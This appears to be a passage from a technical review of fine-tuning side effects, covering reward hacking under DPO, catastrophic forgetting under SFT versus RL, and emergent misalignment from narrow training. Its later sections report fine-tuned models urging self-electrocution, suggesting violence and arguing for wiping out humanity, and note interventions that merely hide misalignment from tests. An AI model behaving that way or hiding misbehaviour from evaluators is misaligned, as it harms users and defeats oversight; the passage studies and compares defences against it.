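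The theory offered for this link contradicts itself. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy can't rise as β rises, citing the usual solution π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, but their derivation ends with entropy rising. Entropy also rises in a simple example where the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and their rewards are 1 and 0. It is 0.16 at β = 0.31, 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.67 at β = 2.38. However, the derivation omits the reference model's probabilities, and when they are included, entropy can rise or fall. A high β could keep the preference data from broadening a narrow reference model, but that effect would have to appear in the measurements.

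Two other measurements give mixed support. The reward models' scores differed more for the high-β policy's responses, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 against 1.80 for low β. But those responses were closer to the reward models' training data, although the paper concludes that a high β pushes responses away from it.

A more basic problem is that Sahoo and colleagues misread the sign of the gap. A positive gap means that the learned score has risen more than accuracy, relative to where each began. They report a mostly negative gap and interpret it as the learned score overestimating true performance, but a negative gap means that the score has risen less than accuracy. Their measure of damage then discards the negative values, which make up most of the record.

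In the low-β run, the gap fell as far as −3 million, so at least one starting value was probably close to zero. If accuracy was zero in the first evaluation, the code would divide later accuracies by about 0.00000012, and an accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of that size. If this guess is right, the most extreme reading came from an improvement in accuracy. Each run also has its own starting values, so the three totals may not be on the same scale.

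The claim could still be true. To test it, researchers could vary the DPO β and the later penalty independently, with at least five values of each and several runs per combination. They should also include the model before DPO, because a very high β leaves the policy almost unchanged. If the claim is right, skipping DPO should therefore lead to about as much hacking as the highest β. The prompts should resemble the reward models' training data, which mathematics problems mostly don't. Researchers should report the learned score and accuracy separately, at equal KL from the starting policy. Testing the entropy explanation would require changing entropy alone, for example by adjusting the sampling temperature of one checkpoint before the second stage.

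## Drift and forgetting when training on demonstrations

SFT has no learned score for the policy to exploit, but it can still damage the model. Training lowers the loss by giving the demonstrated tokens more probability, and each such change moves the model away from its *base model*, the checkpoint where SFT began. The loss does not depend on prompts outside the dataset, so training can ruin abilities that the demonstrations don't exercise. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

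Khan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and recorded both sides of the conflict between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities. The training did not include ARC-C, a set of science questions.

| Step | ARC-C accuracy (%) | MATH accuracy (%) | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 48.1 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1 | 52.5 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
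| 2,000 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2 | 62.4 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

They link the forgetting to the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000. But two-thirds of the drop in the ARC-C score happened before that step, while the held-out loss was still improving. A developer who stopped at the lowest held-out loss would have avoided overfitting but still lost 14.6 points on ARC-C.

### KL on the new task as a predictor

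Reinforcement learning often teaches the same task with much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and on a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO for the language model, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. Stronger models wrote the SFT demonstrations for mathematics and chemistry.

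In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated tests. Scores on the unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so increasing model size did not prevent it.

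To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues designed a task small enough that they could train a network on it to convergence hundreds of times. The three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 6 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained the network both on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

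A quadratic curve in the KL from the base model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same curve fitted reinforcement learning and SFT, including two arbitrary ways of choosing the SFT labels. Total variation distance explained 80%, changes in the network's weights at most 58%, and changes in its internal activations at most 55%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

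This KL is practical because a developer can compute it using only the new task's prompts, without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

### Why the model's own samples stay closer

Many policies can solve a task perfectly, and some can be much further from the base model than others. For example, a base model might answer a question correctly in its own wording 60% of the time and in the dataset's wording 10% of the time.

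| Policy | Own wording | Dataset's wording | Wrong answers | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Base model with wrong answers removed | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always the dataset's wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Sampling from the base model and discarding wrong answers gives the distribution in the second row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no error-free policy has a smaller reverse KL from the base model. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest error-free policy. This second proof assumes conditions on the set of policies that neural networks generally don't meet. SFT moves the model toward the distribution of its labels, which may be the one in the third row.

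Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong responses. An experiment on the chemistry questions tested the two differences separately.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current policy | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current policy | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Other models | No |

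1–0 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. On-policy data therefore accounted for both the lower forgetting and the smaller KL at equal accuracy. But SimPO's wrong responses came from an external model, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of combining SFT with corrections of the model's own mistakes.

For a more direct test on the parity task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest error-free distribution for each image, drew labels from it, and trained on them with ordinary SFT. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

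### Which direction of KL

Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the base model and π is the fine-tuned model, predicted forgetting best. It increases when the fine-tuned model stops giving responses that the base model would give, which fits the idea of forgetting. The theorem about reinforcement learning, however, concerns reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀).

The experiments give little reason to prefer forward or reverse KL. Reverse KL explained 93% of the variation in the parity task, only three points less than forward KL. The oracle gives no reason to prefer one either. Shenfeld and colleagues define it by forward KL, which is infinite for every error-free policy if the base model ever makes a mistake. All those policies share the infinite part, and minimising the rest gives the base model with its wrong answers removed, the same distribution that minimises reverse KL.

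### Old behaviour and new behaviour as two modes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested on the other two tasks as well as mathematics and safety. After SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B lost between 27.8 and 38.5 points on the other tests, depending on the training task. After GRPO it lost at most 3.4 points. SFT on Countdown cut the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%.

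These results seem to conflict with the usual account of KL. SFT minimises forward KL from the data, which penalises a model for missing anything the target contains. On that account, forward KL should preserve old behaviour and reverse KL should abandon it. Chen and colleagues explain the opposite result using a target made of two bell curves, an "old" one for prior knowledge and a "new" one for the task. They measure forgetting and learning by how much the policy overlaps each curve.

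If the policy is a single bell curve centred on the old bump, the usual account is correct. By the time the policy covers 90% more of the new bump, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the policy starts with two bumps, one already on the old behaviour, reverse KL moves the second bump to the new target and leaves the first largely alone. Forward KL stretches the second bump and draws probability away from the first, which loses 0.12 of its overlap with the old behaviour. A smaller learning rate prevents that loss, but then the policy fails to reach the new target.

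A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the two-bump case is closer to practice. The simulation is still weaker support than it looks. Its forward-KL samples come only from the new bump, so that loss doesn't reward keeping the old one, and neither does SFT on a narrow dataset. The main text says the target for reverse KL is also the new bump, but the appendix gives the full mixture. If the appendix is right, the reverse-KL target included the old behaviour and the comparison was uneven. Training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new bump was far from where the policy started.

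### How fresh the samples must be

In the language-model experiments, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between responses to the same prompt, also caused little forgetting. But it learned less too (7.5 points on Countdown for Llama-3.1-8B, against GRPO's 60.4), and a model that changes less tends to forget less. Even so, these results and the four-way test on chemistry questions together make on-policy data the most likely explanation for the low forgetting.

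In Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the base model once, before training, then kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. This still caused severe forgetting. When they instead sampled new responses at the start of each epoch, in Iterative-SFT, the model matched ordinary SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting.

The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with the theory. Self-SFT trains on the base model's own correct answers, which in *RL's Razor* are the error-free distribution closest to the base model. But five samples poorly represent a distribution over long texts, and repeated passes train the model towards those exact strings. Training can therefore move the model far from the base model even when the data come from a nearby distribution.

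Iterative-SFT is limited when the demonstrations are fixed, because it needs a way to check new responses and uses the demonstrations only for that check. The model therefore can't learn an answer it never produces. In a later comparison on medical calculations, Iterative-SFT raised accuracy from the base model's 13.3% to 29.0%, while ordinary SFT raised it to 57.4%.

Khan and colleagues propose a method that needs no checker. They run SFT once, save ten checkpoints and have each answer every prompt. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on these answers and the original demonstrations, giving the demonstrations a quarter of the weight. On MATH, the resulting model did about as well as SFT with one attempt per problem (62.8% against 62.4%) and better with 100 attempts (74.0% against 66.0%), which suggests that it kept more ways of solving a problem. They report less forgetting than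 with SFT, but more than with reinforcement learning.

### A KL term in the SFT loss

A simpler option keeps the demonstrations and adds a penalty for leaving the base model:

loss = −log π(y_t) + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over the demonstrated tokens y_t.

Both terms condition on the demonstration up to that token. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* that training on both together is the same as ordinary training towards a blended target, with weight α = 1/(1 + λ) on the demonstrated token and the rest on the base model's distribution. If the base model gives the token a probability of 0.2, the target is 0.93 for λ = 0.1 and 0.6 for λ = 1, compared with 1 for plain SFT.

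The term uses the base model's fixed predictions as a reference, but only at positions in the demonstrations. It does not directly constrain the model's answers to other prompts, where forgetting happens.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recorded runs of a software agent. With λ = 0.1, the average forward KL per token on held-out runs fell from 0.073 nats under SFT to 0.043. The loss hardly changed (0.377 against 0.376). But the average score on three tests outside the training task was 51.6%, slightly below SFT's 52.4% and well below the base model's 60.6%.

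### Capping each update

Proximal SFT (PSFT) adapts the clipping rule of PPO. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat every demonstrated token as an action with the same positive reward. With ρ for the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a recent copy, training maximises the average of

min(ρ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where clip limits ρ to the range given.

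For a constant positive reward, this equals min(ρ, 1 + ε). With ε = 0.28, a token whose probability starts at 0.20 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.256. When a newer copy of the model replaces the old one, the probability can rise again. Over ten replacements, a rarer token's probability could grow almost twelvefold. PSFT keeps each copy fixed only for a while, so it does not limit the total distance from the base model.

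Clipping also depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO's ratio as a noisy single-token estimate of the change in the whole distribution. If the demonstrated token's probability stays at 0.20 while the other 0.80 moves from sensible words to nonsense, ρ remains 1 and clipping has no effect.

Zhu and colleagues report that PSFT matched SFT on the training task and did better outside it, in experiments on mathematics, human values and images. In the software-agent experiments, the PSFT model stayed very close to the base model, with a KL of 0.0026, and kept its other abilities, but it solved 53 of 89 software problems, one fewer than the base model. Li and colleagues used published settings, in which PSFT has one-fiftieth of SFT's learning rate and three times as many steps. The model may have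 learned so little because of the low learning rate rather than the clipping.

A related method, in *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), applies ordinary SFT to tokens that the current model gives at least a set probability and limits the update on less likely ones. This avoids the large updates that unlikely tokens cause, but those may be the tokens the demonstrations are needed for. Li and colleagues tried a different rule that also plays down unlikely tokens, weighting each token's loss by its current probability, and the model solved only 40 of the 89 problems. Much of the weight had gone to filler words and fixed formatting.

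### A moving target

Anchored Learning replaces the demonstrated tokens with a target that stays near the current model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, first run ordinary SFT and freeze the result, π_SFT. They then start again from the base model. In each round t they form a target

q_t = (1 − α) · π_t + α · π_SFT

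and train the model to minimise KL(q_t ‖ π) on the dataset's text. Their default version averages logits instead of probabilities. π_SFT stays fixed throughout, and q_t stays fixed within a round. For the version above, they prove that KL(q_t ‖ π_t) is at most α · KL(π_SFT ‖ π_t), so each target is a limited distance away.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics (iGSM), medical calculations (MedCalc) and instruction following (IFEval). "Other" is the average of six tests outside the training task, four of them on code. All figures are percentages.

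| Method | iGSM | Other | MedCalc | Other | IFEval | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.4 | 57.1 | 13.3 | 57.1 | 39.8 | 57.1 |
| SFT | 100.0 | 1.7 | 57.4 | 2.6 | 69.4 | 51.6 |
| SFT with a KL term | 60.6 | 11.9 | 35.6 | 9.2 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT at a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.8 | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 65.2 | 54.2 |

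Anchored Learning has the best balance here, but most of the recovery on the two calculation tasks comes from the lower learning rate alone. Its advantage over just lowering the learning rate varies. With Llama-3.2-3B, Anchored Learning scored 99.4% on iGSM, compared with 64.8% for the lower learning rate alone, but on IFEval it scored 60.0%, compared with 64.2%. It also takes 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as SFT.

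Wang and colleagues found that a reverse KL term with λ = 0.2 did worse than the lower learning rate on both calculation tasks, for both new and old abilities. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, because one term pulls the model towards the data and the other pulls it towards a fixed model that becomes less suitable as training proceeds.

Wang and colleagues' theory only partly explains why Anchored Learning works. With α = 0.5, if each of five rounds matched its target exactly, the final model would be a mixture of 97% π_SFT and 3% base model. On iGSM, π_SFT had lost nearly all its other abilities. The benefit must therefore come from rounds that fall short of their targets, or from changes that the small steps avoid on text outside the dataset. The theory bounds each step only on the dataset's text, and the paper reports accuracies but no measured KL from the base model, so the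 results don't show that smaller drift caused the benefit.

### Varying the strength from turn to turn

Privilege-Guided SFT (PG-SFT), which Li and colleagues propose, uses the blended target of the KL term but chooses its weight α separately for each turn of an agent's run. The weight comes from the frozen base model. The code scores the turn's tokens twice, once normally and once after inserting a hint about the action the agent takes next. With b_t for a token's probability without the hint and s_t for its probability with it,

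α = Σ max(s_t − b_t, 0) / Σ (1 − b_t), summed over the tokens of the turn.

For example, suppose the hint changes the probabilities of a turn's three tokens from 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The gains total 0.6 out of a possible 1.6, so α is 0.375. The target for the last token is then 0.2 + 0.375 · 0.8 = 0.5. Training minimises the KL divergence from this target to the model. A high α means that most of the turn follows once the action is known, so training can concentrate on the decision. The target stays near the base model when α is low, which suggests that much of the turn is one writer's style.

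To test whether varying α between turns matters, they also trained with α = 0.35 on every turn, which is close to PG-SFT's average. The table shows how many software problems Qwen3.5-4B solved and, in the last column, its average percentage on the other three tests.

| Method | KL per token | Software (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Coding (of 120) | Other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
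| Base model | 0 | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 60.6 |
| SFT | 0.0732 | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 52.4 |
| KL term, λ = 0.1 | 0.0431 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 51.6 |
| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 60.7 |
| Fixed α = 0.35 | 0.0057 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 62.6 |
| PSFT | 0.0026 | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 | 60.1 |

PG-SFT matches SFT on software problems and the base model on other tasks. The version with a fixed α has a similar KL but solves nine fewer software problems, so where the model departs from its base appears to matter. But each result comes from one training run, and Li and colleagues allowed extra attempts on some problems only after earlier attempts had failed. On a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, PG-SFT solved 27 software problems, compared with 31 for SFT and 18 for the base model, and again kept most other abilities.

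### Whether KL causes forgetting

Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL term reduces drift without reliably preserving capability. Their table supports a narrower conclusion. Training with α = 0.35 everywhere is equivalent to SFT with a KL term at λ = 1.86, and it kept the average on other tests above the base model's. The term with λ = 0.1 may have been too weak, since it puts 91% of the target on the demonstrated token. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, retention was better even with λ = 0.1 than with plain SFT (60.4% against 52.2%), although the λ = 0.1 model trained for 32 steps and the SFT model for 156. Across the table, models with a KL below 0.01 kept their other abilities and models above 0.04 did not, but within each group, KL is a poor guide to how much a model retained.

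Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. The next table gives the average drop on other tests in percentage points, with the forward KL from the base model in brackets.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
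| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot the least in every row. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 on a different task. The overall correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL would explain about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% in *RL's Razor*. Part of the gap may come from pooling tasks with very different typical KL values.

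The best evidence that KL plays a causal role in forgetting is the oracle SFT experiment, because the experimenters chose the labels and forgetting fell as predicted. But choosing labels close to the base model's own answers lowers the KL and also makes each update smaller and less likely to disturb parameters that other tasks use. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger change in KL pointed more towards higher loss on the clothing pictures. This is equally consistent with KL causing forgetting and with large, disruptive updates causing both. The researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

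No theorem establishes that KL on the new task predicts forgetting. Pinsker's inequality limits how much a model's outputs can differ only on the prompts where the KL is measured, and forgetting concerns other prompts. For example, two models can agree on every software run in a dataset and disagree completely about chemistry. KL on the new task can predict forgetting only to the extent that both come from the same changes to shared parameters. Penalizing that KL may make it a poor predictor, since training can keep it low on the dataset's text while the model keeps changing on other text.

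A better test would vary the KL penalty weight λ from about 0.1 to 10, keep the demonstrations, learning rate and number of steps fixed, and repeat each run several times. It should also measure KL on prompts unrelated to the task. This would show whether the penalty fails because the model still drifts on those prompts or because KL is a poor measure of lost ability even on them. Until someone runs this test, developers have reason to try a lower learning rate before adding a KL term, and to test old abilities directly. Even direct tests can miss changes other than lost abilities, such as the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows narrow training.

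## How training on a narrow dataset changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also add behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The trained model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

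Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training subject. The harmful content must also lie outside that subject, and the change must be more than a loss of competence. So if a model is trained on bad medical advice and gives more bad medical advice, that doesn't count. Researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad legal and financial advice, reward hacking on harmless tasks, and even unpopular aesthetic preferences.

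Most studies measure misalignment as Betley and colleagues did. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on the original eight questions, which were picked after the fact because their answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

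### Why closeness to the dataset cannot prevent it

Suppose a dataset contains only harmful answers to medical questions, and the reference model answers any question harmfully 0.1% of the time. Two policies have learned the medical task equally well but differ on everything else. The table gives the smallest reverse KL consistent with each rate of harmful answers.

| Policy | Harmful medical answers | Harmful answers elsewhere | KL on medical prompts (nats) | KL on other prompts (nats) |
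|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 60% | 0.1% | 3.47 | 0 |
| Broad | 60% | 40% | 3.47 | 2.09 |

If the two policies give the same probabilities on medical prompts, they have the same SFT loss and the same distance from the data distribution. A KL penalty computed on the training prompts is also the same for both because, as with forgetting, it does not directly constrain answers to other prompts.

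A KL penalty on other prompts does separate the two. If the reverse KL on those prompts stays below 0.02 nats per response, the policy can answer at most about 1.2% of them harmfully. This limit is tighter than the ten-percentage-point increase that Pinsker's inequality would allow, because the reference model almost never answers harmfully. Both limits apply only to the prompts measured, which the developer has to choose without help from the dataset.

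Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's answers to other prompts because the same parameters produce every answer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal vectors for each prompt before and after narrow fine-tuning. They could reconstruct the shifts in the vectors for unrelated test prompts using the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' vectors had shifted. The reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Test prompts whose vectors overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted in more similar ways, though this relationship was much weaker at the last layer than at a middle layer, where it was strong. This suggests that a KL penalty should include prompts the model represents much like the training prompts, but Zhang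 and colleagues did not test this.

### Confining the bad behaviour to medicine

Soligo and Turner trained a model that followed the narrow policy in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update that preceded their 2026 paper of almost the same name. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice had produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

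They first tried adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When a twelfth were bad, the rate of broad misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

Next, they added a KL term to the training loss. Each medical example had a question, a correct answer and an incorrect answer, and GPT-4o rewrote it as a close parallel on another subject, such as finance. Training minimised the SFT loss on the bad medical advice plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the rewritten examples. Because these examples included incorrect answers, the term also kept the model's predictions on harmful text close to the original model's. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned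 answers to the general questions.

Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers in ordinary testing, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and Turner scaled up the fine-tuned parameters without further training. These models had already learned the broad behaviour, but too weakly for it to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty showed no broad misalignment even after the same scaling.

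### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

To find out why ordinary training leads to the broad solution, Soligo and Turner compared narrow and broad versions of three kinds of fine-tuning: a single vector added to the model's activations at one layer, a small adapter, and a larger adapter. They scaled each set of trained parameters up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data. Even when each solution was scaled to its best size, the broad one had a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with smaller parameters.

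They also mixed noise into the parameters, using

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where x is the trained vector or matrix and y is noise at right angles to it. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

Staying close to the dataset therefore makes the problem worse here, because the broad solution fits the medical examples better than the narrow one does. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model would instead favour the narrow solution to some extent, even if applied only on the training prompts, because the broad solution had about twice the KL from the original model on both medical and general questions.

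It is odd that a model which misbehaves everywhere has a lower loss on medical questions than one trained to misbehave only there. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise medical questions. For example, if the broad model gives each harmful token a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives 0.6 when it recognises the subject and 0.01 in the 5% of cases when it doesn't, its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.72, because the logarithmic loss is very large when the probability is close to zero. Another commenter objected that language models are very good at telling when a question is medical, and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The explanation remains a guess because the team had not yet measured the loss token by token.

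When Soligo and Turner removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the bad medical advice, the model reverted to the broad solution, both with the added vector and with the adapters. The penalty had been keeping the model narrow, so it would have to stay in place for as long as training on those data continued. The experiment doesn't show that later training on harmless data would undo the restriction.

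### Penalties and added data compared

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't design a separate KL dataset for every customer. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) looked for defences that such a company could apply to any dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each.

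One defence was a KL penalty with strength λ = 0.1, computed on the training data itself. Another, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the trained and original models' internal vectors at every fifth layer. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to those vectors during training, so that training pushes the parameters less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting similarly adds an instruction to be malicious during training and then removes it.

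The last defence, interleaving, mixes in ordinary instruction data amounting to 5% of the training set. Kaczér and colleagues also selected these examples by how much lower the answer's probability was under a set of deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. They left out refusals, which would otherwise dominate the selection and make general answers less coherent.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter results as percentages, averaged over the four datasets. The training-subject column shows how well the model still learned the harmful task. Kaczér and colleagues use this to judge whether a defence still allows the model to learn narrow tasks.

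| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

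The KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90% on each dataset, but it also halved what the model learned about the training subject. On the legal data, no penalty strength removed the general misalignment while preserving the taught behaviour. At a strength of λ = 0.03, the model gave misaligned answers to 18.4% of general questions and 19.6% of legal ones, and at λ = 0.1 the rates fell to 3.0% and 9.2%. A penalty on the training text would be expected to have this effect, because it acts on the taught behaviour first. The exception was insecure code, where λ = 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the coding behaviour almost unchanged.

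LDIFS, a feature-space penalty, had almost no effect on anything at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It didn't slow the learning of the harmful task either, so it was probably too weak throughout. The result is therefore little evidence about the effects of a feature-space penalty strong enough to constrain the model.

The KL penalty impaired learning on some benign tasks but not others. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions after the operators had swapped meanings, so that, for example, a plus sign meant multiplication. The model solved 30% to 38% of these problems after ordinary SFT, but at most 1% after SFT with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty may have affected the two tasks differently because the original model, which scored zero on both, was confidently wrong about the operators but only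 unsure in Faroese. The other defences did not impair either task much. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, however, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with the KL penalty, but fell to 38% with preventive steering at the strength used above.

Selected interleaving looks best in the table, but it did not consistently beat random data on the 32-billion-parameter model. With 5% added data, random examples did slightly better on legal and security advice, while selected ones did better on code and medical advice. Answers written by the original model were about as effective on this model and kept general answers more coherent. Apart from the mathematics test and a repeat of the Faroese one, nearly all these figures come from single runs.

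Soligo and Turner added five good examples for every bad one and did not prevent broad misalignment, which is also hard to reconcile with the success of interleaving. Their good examples were advice on particular subjects, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used varied everyday requests, which are probably closer to the general test questions. If so, interleaving may mainly prevent misalignment on the kinds of prompt it includes. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some interventions hide the misalignment, so that a model passes the standard questions but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the training context.

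### Stopping before the effect appears

Early stopping limits how much a model's behaviour can change on every prompt, including untested ones. It needs neither a penalty nor extra data, but it works only if the model learns the task before it starts to misbehave elsewhere.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to somebody who betrayed their trust, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies controls for any damage that training on code in general might do.

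Only two models showed a significant gap with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed. For the runs that showed the effect, the table gives the last checkpoint without a significant gap and how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Run | Final gap in score | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 1 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3 |
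| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 2 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 2 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0 |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. Misalignment developed later than task performance, but not always late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint came a fifth of the way through a single pass over the data, and few developers would call training beyond that point overtraining.

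"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant gap, so a small effect could already be present. Finding the checkpoint also required a matching model trained on secure code. Most developers won't have one, but they could compare each checkpoint with the original model instead.

Stopping early may also leave some of the change in place. Schreiber and Goldstein instructed early-stopped models to be evil or malicious, or to write insecure code. Under these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B produced misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure twin. When told to be evil, however, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 produced them 45% of the time, closer to the secure twin's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

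OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. The gap between the twins shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the task performance. A lower learning rate also accounted for much of the reduction in forgetting in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

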